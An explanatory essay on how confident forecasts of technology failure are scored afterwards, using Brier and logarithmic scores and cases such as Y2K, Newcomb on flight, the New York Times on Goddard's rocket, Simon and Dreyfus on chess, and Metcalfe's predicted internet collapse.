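# How confident forecasts of technology failure have been scored afterwards

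## Kinds of failure forecast and how a forecast is scored

A failure forecast is a prediction that a technology will not work, will break down, will stop improving or will not manage a stated task. The most famous one in computing was for 1 January 2000. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900, and in the late 1990s commentators warned of failures in everything from accounting software to lifts and air navigation. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in its final report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), found hundreds of computer problems but no serious disruption.

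Y2K forecasts differed too much in severity to be scored as one. Ed Yardeni, a financial analyst at Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 percent, as LA Weekly reported at the time. A columnist in MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999) expected "a few pretty bad situations" and no catastrophe. Other people expected the end of the world as they knew it and stored water and canned food. The quiet January of 2000 showed that this last prediction was wrong, but it barely counted against the columnist's.

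Americans had spent an estimated $100 billion on the Y2K problem, much of it on remediation, which means finding and repairing date errors before the deadline. The Senate committee judged the expense necessary. In its view the warnings led to a prevented failure, one that did not happen because people acted. The economist Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most such spending around the world was wasted, since little went wrong even where people had repaired little. If he is right, the warnings were mostly a false alarm, and the computers would have kept running anyway. Both views are consistent with computers working on 2 January, so that outcome alone can't show which is correct.

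### Five kinds of claim

Failure forecasts come in five kinds: that a technology can never work, that it will break down by a date, that its progress will reach a limit, that it will fail at a stated task, and that it will fail commercially. People shift between these claims in conversation, but evidence that refutes one may not refute a similar one.

A single success refutes a forecast that something will never work. The claim that a powered aeroplane could not carry a person was shown to be wrong in December 1903, when the Wright brothers flew theirs. Repeated failures cannot confirm such a forecast, because a later attempt may succeed. A proof can, as when Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, but few claims about machines have a proof of that sort. A forecast with a date can be settled either way. For example,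 "not by the end of 2027" becomes false on the day the thing happens, and true once 2027 ends if it has not. Without a proof, a person who only forecasts "never" can be scored as wrong or unresolved, but not as right. A scorer who wants to give credit for the years of failure so far has to convert the claim into "not yet" and say so.

A forecast that a system will break down by a certain date fails if the date passes and the system still runs, provided the forecaster said which system and how bad the breakdown would be. But forecasters often leave out the condition "unless somebody repairs it", and if people do repair the system, the outcome is a weak test of the forecast. Quiggin pointed out that this was comfortable for those who urged comprehensive remediation, because they could always credit a quiet outcome to the repairs. Evidence against the forecast therefore has to come mainly from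 places where nobody made the repairs.

A forecast of a limit must specify a quantity and a level to be scored. If an engineer says that a kind of chip will never run faster than some speed, one faster chip proves the forecast wrong. A forecast that "progress will slow down" is much harder to score, because it must also specify a rate and a period, and a single year without progress could result from either a lasting limit or a pause.

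Forecasts that a technology will fail at a stated task now often concern language models, which are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. How such a forecast is scored depends on what counts as doing the task. The first demonstration is the first verified occasion on which a system does the task, and it refutes a forecast that the system cannot do it, however often the system fails otherwise. Reliable performance means doing the task at a stated high success rate under ordinary conditions, so one success in fifty runs does not refute a forecast that a system will not do the task reliably. Researchers often compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Once the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, which is called benchmark saturation, scores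 level off because they have little room left to rise. This is not evidence that the technology has stopped improving.

Commercial failure is a separate kind of failure, judged by sales, profits or survival to a given year. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, so anyone who had predicted that it would not fly was wrong. But only two airlines bought it, which made a prediction that airlines would not want it close to right.

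### What a forecast needs before anyone can judge it

A resolution criterion is the rule that determines what observation makes a forecast true or false, and ideally the forecaster fixes it in advance. Yardeni's 70 percent forecast is unusually well suited to scoring because it includes a number. But the short version in LA Weekly gives no criterion for how deep the slump had to be, how many countries it had to affect, or when it had to begin. It also leaves unclear whether a recession that began in 2001 for unrelated reasons would count.

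The last of those questions is partly about the horizon, the time between a forecast and the date by which it is to be judged. A longer horizon makes a predicted breakdown more likely to happen, since there are more years in which something can break. But a forecast that a machine will not manage a task becomes more likely to be wrong, since engineers have more years to make it work.

A reference class is a set of similar past cases from which a forecaster takes a first probability, and the base rate is how often the event happened in that set. Most of the argument is over which class to choose. Quiggin asked why earlier awkward dates, such as leap years, had not caused serious trouble in computers. In that class, the base rate of disaster was about zero. A worried programmer could have answered that the class did not fit because no leap year had threatened so many systems at once. Both points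 have merit. A base rate of zero from a handful of cases supports a low probability, but not a probability of zero.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The usual way to mark a forecast that carries a probability goes back to a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that forecasters played the marking system, stating whatever would score well in place of what they believed. His remedy was to square the error. Write p for the stated probability of an event, and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for one forecast is

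(p − o)²

and the Brier score for a set of forecasts is the average. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance that a technology will fail. If the failure comes, the score is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025. If it does not, the score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which is 361 times as much.

When forecasts are scored by squared error, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives an example. A person who believes that an event has a 60% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. Announcing 90% to sound decisive raises the expected penalty to 0.33, and announcing certainty raises it to 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when nobody can expect to do better by misstating their belief.

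The logarithmic score is the main alternative and is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The table gives both scores for a forecast of failure.

| Stated chance of failure | Brier, failure comes | Brier, no failure | Logarithmic, failure comes | Logarithmic, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
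| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Published scores do not all follow these conventions. Brier's own score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, reverses the sign so that higher scores are better.

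A forecaster who says 95% is claiming to be wrong only once in twenty times, so the Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes each error heavily. Suppose two people forecast the same list of failures, one saying 70% every time and the other 95%. The 95% forecaster scores 0.0875 better than the other each time a failure happens and 0.4125 worse each time it doesn't, and so does better overall only if more than 82.5% of the failures happen. If 70% happen, the 95% forecaster averages 0.2725, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% every time without knowing anything.

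Brier made the same point with ten example rain forecasts, writing that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". It rained on three of the ten days. On the 0-to-1 scale, his example forecasts scored about 0.095. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every day, the base rate, would have scored 0.21, and one who said "no rain" every day would have scored 0.30, despite being right on seven days out of ten.

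The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced near-certainty even more heavily. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, compares predictions of 99% and 99.9%. Going from the first to the second raises the score by about 0.009 if the prediction is right and lowers it by about 2.3 if it is wrong. A forecaster who gave a technology no chance of success receives an infinite penalty once it is shown to work. MacKay cites Cromwell's rule, which is never to state a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scots to think it possible that they were mistaken. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of an online forecasting tournament, used the Brier score and noted that a logarithmic score would need adjusted figures, because probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 were not uncommon in the data.

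The Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree about which forecaster did better, which matters for anyone who says "never". *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true chance of one in ten, to which one forecaster assigns 0% and another 25%. Their average Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, where lower is better, so the forecaster who ruled the event out beats the one who somewhat overestimated its chance. The paper treats this as a reason to distrust the Brier score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends choosing a score to suit the task, and accepts that the Brier score may be adequate where overconfidence is less dangerous. Forecasting contests have not settled on one score either. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast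 evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

The Brier score is probably safer for old failure forecasts, because most of them use words like "impossible" or "doomed", and a scorer decades later has to turn those words into a number. For a wrong forecast, choosing 99.9% instead of 99% changes the Brier score by less than 0.02 but the logarithmic score by 2.3, and that difference would come entirely from the scorer's guess. The case for the logarithmic score, which is harsher, is stronger when the forecaster gave the number and other people were going to rely on it to skip precautions.

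Neither score can show from a single forecast that the probability was wrong, since an event with a 5 percent chance does sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, a scorer can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid gives the standard example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run. Calibration alone is of limited use, because a forecaster who states the correct base rate of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

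### The steps in order

To score a past failure forecast, the scorer first finds its original wording, date, horizon and any probability the forecaster gave or implied. A paraphrase can easily turn "probably not soon" into "never", which deserves a very different score. The scorer then judges the outcome against a resolution criterion, preferably the forecaster's own. If the failure did not happen, the scorer also checks whether somebody prevented it, because a warning that people heeded should not count as an ordinary miss.

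The next step is to score the whole record, because a single famous blunder or lucky hit is weak evidence on its own. It takes many forecasts to reduce the effect of luck. MacKay calculates that, over 100 questions with near-even odds, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten points still has about a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true probabilities. A record long enough to be informative provides a base rate for the next confident prediction that a technology will fail.

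## Establishing what was forecast

Failure forecasts change as people repeat them. Writers leave out conditions, round numbers up, and sometimes credit a remark to someone who never made it. After finding the first printed text, with its date and context, a scorer separates forecasts from statements about the present, since "no machine can do this" may mean only that no machine could do it that year.

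The scorer next establishes the forecast's deadline and how confident the author was, and often has to infer both. It also helps to record the author's reason, because the scorer can mark it separately from the forecast. If the reason contains a mistake in physics, the scorer can mark it wrong as soon as it is published, even if the forecast doesn't fall due for decades.

### Simon Newcomb on flight

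Simon Newcomb was one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, and many lists of failed prophets include him as the man who proved that people could not fly. He published the argument at least three times. In "Is the Airship Coming?", published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901, he wrote that a vehicle able to carry even one man from place to place would require the discovery of "some new metal or some new force". He published a longer article, "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", in the Independent on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In 1906 he made it a chapter of his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

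The sentence people usually quote comes from the book, where Newcomb claims that nobody can combine "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" into a practicable machine for flying people long distances. He thought this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact could be.

The wording of this sentence, which writers often date to 1903, may have changed between printings. In the preface to *Side-lights on Astronomy*, Newcomb credited the chapter mainly to the Independent and partly to McClure's. There is some sign of a change in a line from the Independent quoted by Today in Science History, a website that collects quotations. In that line Newcomb thinks it "quite likely" that the twentieth century will see natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird, while in the book he calls this only "not impossible". A newspaper digest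 of the Independent article, *The Prospects for Flying*, repeats his main argument about size, so that argument dates from 1903. The book's date can also mislead, because one scan of the preface reads "June, 1900", before either article existed.

The score depends on the sentence's date. In October 1903 it would have been a forecast, but by 1906 the Wrights had settled part of the question. In 1904 Octave Chanute, an engineer who knew them, reported in The Popular Science Monthly that they seemed to have succeeded, and in October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles without landing.

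The words "long distances" also affect what counts as refuting the sentence in the book. The best flight of 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet. That refuted the 1901 article, in which Newcomb expected the first successful flyer to be built by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect, but it was not quite enough to refute the book's sentence. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* used a better test, comparing the sentence with Harry Atwood's 1911 journey between those cities.

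Newcomb gave no deadline and no probability. His comparison with physical fact suggests 99% or more, though earlier in the same chapter he wrote that the main difficulty "may prove insurmountable", which sounds more like 80%. He also allowed that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity, might change the answer. His forecast was still wrong, because the Wrights flew without either, using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which existed when he wrote. At 99% his Brier score is 0.98 and at 80% it is 0.64, both much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

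### Which premise failed

Newcomb's main argument starts from geometry. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its volume and therefore its weight increase eightfold, but its wing area increases only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. In general, weight grows with the cube of length and wing area with the square, so the load on each square foot rises in proportion to length.

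He imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case that could fly around a room carrying a button. A copy twice the size might carry two or three buttons, but not more than four, and after enough enlargements the machine could not lift itself. He thought animals followed the same rule, since most fliers are insects and the largest flier, the condor, weighs much less than a man and supposedly has trouble taking off after a large meal.

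The geometry is correct. The Wrights had run into the problem as boys, when they built bigger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones flew worse. But the lift of a wing depends on speed as well as area:

lift ∝ area × speed²

A machine k times as long needs k times as much lift from each square foot of wing, which it gets by flying √k times as fast. Doubling the length therefore requires about 41% more speed, which makes flight harder but doesn't rule it out.

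Newcomb knew this. Earlier in the chapter he wrote that a plane surface could bear any required weight at a suitable speed, and that one ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's objection that an inventor could avoid the cube law by changing the design instead of enlarging it. By his own account, then, the law ruled out very little.

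Newcomb's conclusion depended on two other premises. One was that a pilot who slowed down could not land safely, since "once he stops he falls a dead mass". Otto Lilienthal had already made around two thousand glider flights in Germany in the 1890s and landed safely after nearly all of them. The other premise was that engines and wings would be too heavy. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had tested this and reported, in the text that appears as *Langley Experiments Means*, that one horsepower could hold up over 200 pounds in level flight at a little over 60 feet per second, before allowing for losses. The Wrights' engine gave about 12 horsepower for a machine and pilot of roughly 750 pounds, or one horsepower for every 62 pounds, which left a wide margin for losses.

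Newcomb also overestimated the wings that flight would require. In 1901 he asked for a metal sheet twenty metres on each side, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. The Wrights' wings were cloth on a wooden frame and had about an eighth of that area.

In the month Newcomb's first article appeared, Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that wings and engines were already good enough. *The Wright Brothers* quotes the lecture, in which he named balance and steering as the remaining difficulty and called all others minor. He had the same evidence as Newcomb, and had also flown gliders.

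### One million to ten million years

On 7 October 1903 Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River. Two days later the New York Times published an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The editorial suggested that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become fit for flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. On that scale, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years", provided they could also overcome the problem of the relation between weight and strength.

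The number is a joke, but modern writers have often scored it as an estimate. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, from an association of aviation enthusiasts, takes the lower figure literally and subtracts the 69 days the Wrights needed. Edwards (2025), in *In 1903, the New York Times predicted*, has "at least 10,000,000 years" in the headline, which presents the top of the range as the minimum.

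The editorial does contain a serious forecast. The writer thought that effort would be better spent elsewhere, because builders never make a machine exactly as designed and flight would tolerate less error than other uses. This reason was weak, since a pilot with good controls can correct for many such errors. A fair restatement of the forecast might be "no useful flying machine for several decades", at about 90% confidence. That forecast is wrong and scores 0.81, even if we ignore the editorial's figure of a million years.

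Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes a second editorial, from 10 December 1903, that urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airship experiments. The advice was defensible, since his machine had crashed again two days before and he never built one that carried a person. But the editorial was wrong within a week as a forecast about flight in general.

### The New York Times on Goddard's rocket

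Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, wanted to send instruments higher than balloons could go. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (Goddard, 1919), he calculated how large a rocket this would take and added that a small mass could even escape the Earth's gravity. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, the Smithsonian's press release in January 1920 mentioned the Moon, and newspapers put the Moon in their headlines.

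The New York Times responded on 13 January with an editorial that *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reproduces in full. Its writer claimed that once the rocket left the air, exploding its remaining charges would neither speed it up nor keep it going, because the explosion needed "something better than a vacuum against which to react".

This is a mistake about Newton's third law, which states that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. A rocket pushes on the gas that it throws out, and the gas pushes back on the rocket, whether or not there is any air behind it. Goddard's equation of motion shows where air comes in:

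c(1 − k) dm = (M − m) dv + [R + g(M − m)] dt

Here M is the rocket's starting mass, m the mass it has thrown out so far, c the speed of the ejected gas, k the fraction of the ejected material that is spent casing, v the rocket's speed, R the air resistance and g the acceleration of gravity. In empty space far from the Earth, R and g are zero and the equation becomes

(M − m) dv = c(1 − k) dm

The rocket still gains speed, dv, for every bit of mass, dm, that it throws out. Air enters the full equation only through R, which slows the rocket down.

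Goddard had also tested this by firing steel rocket chambers in a vacuum and measuring their recoil. The gas speeds were close to those he had found in air, and he reported this in the outline at the front of the paper that the editorial mocked. The writer's reason was therefore wrong when the newspaper printed it, and a scorer in 1920 could have marked it wrong without waiting for a launch.

The editorial's writer called the rocket "practicable" for reaching the upper atmosphere and allowed that it "may reach the moon" if it gained enough speed before leaving the air and was aimed well. It is therefore wrong to report that the newspaper said a rocket could never get to the Moon. The editorial made a confident error about physics, but its remark about the Moon was hedged and gave no deadline or probability.

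Quotation has made the editorial look blunter than it was. The writer said sarcastically that it "would be absurd" to say Goddard did not understand action and reaction, and that he only seemed to lack high-school knowledge. Smithsonian magazine leaves out the words about absurdity, so the writer appears to make the charge outright. The meaning is much the same, but anyone scoring the editorial's confidence should have the whole sentence.

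On 17 July 1969, with Apollo 11 on its way to the Moon, the newspaper printed a correction saying that "further investigation and experimentation" had confirmed Newton's findings and that it was now definite that a rocket could work in a vacuum. Gruntman objects in *Robert H. Goddard Story* that this makes it sound as if the physics had been unsettled in 1920. He is right, and the difference matters for scoring because a wrong forecast on an open question deserves a bad score on that question, while misstating a known law is an error that more care would have prevented.

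### Simon and Dreyfus on chess

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". The printed version included the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, quotes both this forecast and Simon's prediction that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

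The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess and that Simon's deadline was only two years away. He also described a program that had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. This delighted his critics, who had taken him to mean that computers would never play decent chess. Dreyfus answered that he had been talking about the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction about later ones.

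His defence works for the sentence about amateur chess, which is in the present tense and was accurate. It works less well for the report as a whole, because Dreyfus gave reasons for expecting the trouble to last. He thought a good player first notices which part of the board matters and then calculates, while a program has to count through possible moves, and their number grows exponentially as it looks further ahead. Muehlhauser found that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when it is clear from the rest of the report that he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Someone who reads only one such sentence can easily think Dreyfus ruled something out forever, when his claim was closer to saying that those methods would not achieve it.

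In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. The table gives scores for several versions of the two men's claims. Neither man said how confident he was, so the scores assume 90% confidence in each version.

| Claim as scored | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Simon: a computer will be chess champion by the end of 1967 | No computer came close | 0.81 |
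| Dreyfus, read as: no computer will be champion by the end of 1967 | Correct | 0.01 |
| Dreyfus, read as: no computer will ever play amateur chess | Wrong by 1967 | 0.81 |
| Dreyfus, read as: no computer will ever beat the champion | Wrong in 1997 | 0.81 |

Simon's forecast failed because the event came thirty years after his deadline. He was right that machines would eventually succeed, and he deserves credit for that over anyone who said "never". The fairest reading of Dreyfus is that he was forecasting what machines would do by 1967, since he mentioned Simon's deadline himself and plainly did not expect them to meet it. The statement about amateur chess gets no Brier score because it described the present.

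Dreyfus's reasoning was probably right about how people play chess and too pessimistic about what counting could achieve on much faster machines. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it won largely by the counting that Dreyfus thought unpromising. It also relied on special chips and on chess knowledge from human experts, and its win hardly showed that people play chess by the same method.

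Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus more favourably. He expected a poor argument but came to think that the 1965 criticisms of the field were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. However, he was judging the whole report, of which chess was one part, and he admits that he could not read it without knowing how the next fifty years went.

### Was Simon's optimism typical?

Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement about AI between 1956 and 1973, and several of the best-known figures in that period made bold forecasts, as Simon did. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

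But most early papers in the field give no forecast of this kind. Muehlhauser suggests that the doubters may have been less inclined to write their views down. The earliest survey he found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. By 1972 some of the early excitement had worn off, so the survey can't show what the field thought in 1957, but it does suggest that a scorer should not assume Simon spoke for the whole field.

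Another of Simon's forecasts reads differently in context. People often quote his 1960 statement that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. He overestimated the machines, but he did not predict that people would have no work left.

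### Quotations that spoil the lists

Sometimes nobody can find the original text of a forecast. Many lists of bad predictions include Thomas Watson of IBM saying in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers, but nobody has found a record of it. A likely source is a remark by his son, Thomas Watson Jr., who told shareholders in 1953 that IBM had expected five orders from a sales trip for one of its machines and had received eighteen. Bill Gates has denied saying that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody, and no recording or text of it from the time has turned up. Charles Duell, the head of the U.S. Patent Office in 1899, supposedly announced that everything that could be invented had been invented. But his report for that year described a growing number of patents, and the line resembles a joke that the magazine Punch printed at about that time.

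None of these belongs in a record of forecasts. Including them makes experts look worse at forecasting than they were, and makes the next confident prediction of failure look more foolish than the evidence supports.

A quotation printed in the right year can also be unreliable. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found many reasons to distrust the article, whose author misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled sharing the view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find for this was from 1981. Because the quotation is so doubtful and the evidence for the recollection is so late, neither can be scored as Minsky's 1970 forecast.

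### Clarke's two failures

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistaken predictions of failure into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the vital facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow for them. Clarke's example of a failure of imagination was Auguste Comte, who thought nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Scientists later found that they could learn this by analyzing starlight.

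Newcomb was one of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve, and he fits well. He was willing to imagine new forces, even the control of gravity, but he did not believe that cloth, wire and an engine would be enough for flight. He defended this with a kind of base rate, claiming that people had almost never solved a problem that had defeated their predecessors without first discovering something new.

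Clarke's distinction fits the other cases less well. The editorial writer of 1920 missed the relevant facts, which were in Goddard's paper, so "ignorance" describes the error better than either of Clarke's terms. Dreyfus showed a failure of nerve only if he meant that counting moves would never be enough. The facts about hardware were available, since the mathematician Claude Shannon was already predicting in 1961 that components would shrink greatly within a decade. Clarke's scheme does not cover Simon's error, because Clarke was classifying pessimists.

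The distinction is also easier to apply afterwards than before. In his 1901 article, Newcomb sided with the scientists who had called it absurd to try to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky over Texas, in an experiment funded by Congress. He was equally unimpressed by popular enthusiasm for rainmaking and for flight, and he was right about rainmaking. Collections of famous errors tend to leave out correct forecasts like this one.

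## Deciding whether the predicted failure arrived

Two careful people can read a forecast's original wording and still disagree about whether it came true. The failure may be small or come after the deadline, or the technology may stall on one measure while it improves on another. Sometimes the predicted event happens without the damage that was supposed to follow.

A scorer can judge an ambiguous forecast twice. The first verdict is strict and uses the more demanding reading of the words and the stated date. The second is lenient and uses the reasonable reading most favourable to the forecaster. The choice of rule matters only if the verdicts differ, and the scorer then has to argue for one rule.

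### How large a collapse?

On 4 December 1995, Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted in his column for the trade paper InfoWorld that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University's database of early internet predictions includes the passage. He argued, among other things, that traffic after the O.J. Simpson verdict had choked the network's circuits, that flat monthly fees could not pay for new capacity, and that local telephone monopolies had little reason to sell faster connections.

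The prediction had a clear deadline, but the column did not say how large a failure would count as a collapse. Metcalfe did not mean that the internet would disappear. In a March 1996 column, reposted in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory* (Khare, 1996), he called himself optimistic about the internet in the long run and asked, "where is my collapse?"

In July 1996, Metcalfe proposed calling an internet outage a collapse if more than 50,000 people lost access for more than an hour, a threshold he borrowed from American regulators' rules for telephone outages (Metcalfe 1996, *InfoWorld Column on Netcom-Cisco Ampersand Collapse*). He measured an outage's size by multiplying the number of people affected by the hours they lost. Netcom, an internet provider with 400,000 customers, had gone down for 13 hours that June after an engineer mistakenly typed an ampersand into a router. The outage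 totaled 5.2 million lost user-hours, which Metcalfe called a 5.2 megalapse, or 104 times his threshold.

By this definition his forecast had already come true. In a message that England (1996) answered on a mailing list, Per Gregers Bilse of the European provider EUnet objected that the internet would then have died whenever 100,000 people got no response from IBM's web servers. The objection is a good one, because a threshold is only useful if the two sides disagree about whether it will be crossed. Outages of that size were ordinary, and even someone who expected the internet to do well in 1996 would have expected several.

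Metcalfe's larger unit was the gigalapse, a billion lost user-hours in a single outage. The biggest failure of 1996 came on 7 August at America Online (AOL), then the largest online service in the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Outage at AOL Pulls the Plug on 6 Million Subscribers* (1996), AOL shut its network down for a routine upgrade at 1 a.m. Pacific time and did not get it running again until shortly before 8 p.m. CNNfn's *Case* (1996) gave the number of customers as 6.3 million, so the calculation is

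6.3 million × 19 hours = 119.7 million user-hours ≈ 0.12 gigalapse

Metcalfe's own figure was 118 megalapses, which matches the total for the 6.2 million customers reported in the South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits gigalapse*. Rounding to six million customers gives 114 megalapses. Both are about an eighth of a gigalapse.

These figures are also upper limits, because the method assumes that every subscriber wanted to be online for all 19 hours. If the average subscriber had planned to spend one hour online that day, people lost about six million hours of actual use. AOL had also expected the maintenance to take about two hours, so the unplanned part of the outage came to about 107 million user-hours by the same method.

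AOL would have had to stay down for 159 hours, or more than six and a half days, to produce a gigalapse by itself. Metcalfe's July column cited an estimate of 60 million internet users. With that many users, the whole internet would have had to stop for nearly 17 hours. That is a severe test, but a fair one for a prediction that the internet would "catastrophically collapse".

Some also doubted that an outage at one company could count as a collapse. Scott Bradner, a network engineer at Harvard, argued in *Was Bob a year too early?* (Bradner, 1997) that the internet is a collection of providers and that serious trouble at one or more of them does not bring down the whole. He conceded that this matters little to a user who can't load a page. Metcalfe himself had noted in July that the Netcom failure did not spread across the internet. If a collapse has to spread from network to network, the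 size of the AOL outage may overstate how close it came to one.

Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. In April 1997 he argued before a web conference in Santa Clara that the outages at the providers Netcom, AOL and BBN should count in his favour. According to a Reuters report that MacMullen passed on to a mailing list in *Bob gets his just desserts*, Metcalfe put the question to a voice vote and lost. He tried to substitute a cake iced to look like the column, but the audience booed, so he tore up the real one, liquidised it in a blender and ate it with a spoon.

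Metcalfe conceded less in writing than he seemed to by eating his column. In *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), he told network operators that he ate it only because no gigalapse had occurred. He wrote "again, I was wrong" but also "we were lucky" and "I stand by my story". Luck is a weak defence, because the worst outage of the year reached only 12% of the gigalapse threshold.

The strict verdict is the better one in this case, and Metcalfe accepted it. If "I predict" means 95% confidence, his Brier score is 0.9025 under the gigalapse rule but only 0.0025 under the rule of 50,000 people for an hour. Metcalfe later gave a much milder version of the forecast, telling the South China Morning Post that he had predicted the internet would "slow down and break down occasionally", which hardly anyone would have disputed in 1995.

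### When the failure comes late

In January 1997 Bradner wondered whether Metcalfe had been a year too early. He found it hard to see how providers could keep ahead of the fast-growing demand, and thought the necessary routers and cables might not be available. In May 1999 Metcalfe told a conference in Toronto that the gigalapse would come in 2000. IT World Canada reported that the audience shouted for him to promise to eat this prediction too, but that he made no such promise. He also said he had been off by a factor of ten in 1996, though the factor was about 8.5 by his own figure for AOL.

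No gigalapse is on record for 2000, but much larger outages happened later. On 4 October 2021 a faulty configuration change took down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. DW's *Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp back online* (2021) reported that the outage lasted roughly six hours and that the services had 3.5 billion users. That works out to about 21 billion user-hours, or 21 gigalapses.

Metcalfe should get no credit for the Facebook outage. He predicted a failure in 1996, and most complicated systems will fail badly at some point in 25 years. A gigalapse, or one billion lost user-hours, had also become much easier to reach. In 1996 it meant losing the entire internet for nearly 17 hours. The UN's International Telecommunication Union estimated that 4.9 billion people were online in 2021, so an equivalent failure that year would have cost about 82 billion user-hours. The Facebook outage was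 about a quarter of that, and other websites, including Twitter, kept working.

How much lateness matters depends on what people were going to do with the forecast. In the same 1999 talk, Metcalfe said that internet stocks would crash on 8 November 1999 and stay down for a year, though he admitted that he didn't know enough about the stock market to say so. The Nasdaq index, which held many of these companies, peaked in March 2000, four months after his date, and had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. A saver who sold on 8 November would have missed a rise of about 60% and then avoided a much larger fall. But a trader who had borrowed shares to bet on the crash could have gone bankrupt before it came.

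One workable rule is to allow a grace period proportional to the forecast's horizon, such as a tenth of it, and to record anything later as a miss, noting the delay. Metcalfe's first horizon was about thirteen months, so he would have had until early February 1997. The crash came four months late on a six-month horizon, so that forecast also fails, though a lenient judge could reasonably mention how close it was. The scorer has to set the grace period before looking at the outcomes, to avoid stretching it for a preferred forecaster.

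### Running out of addresses

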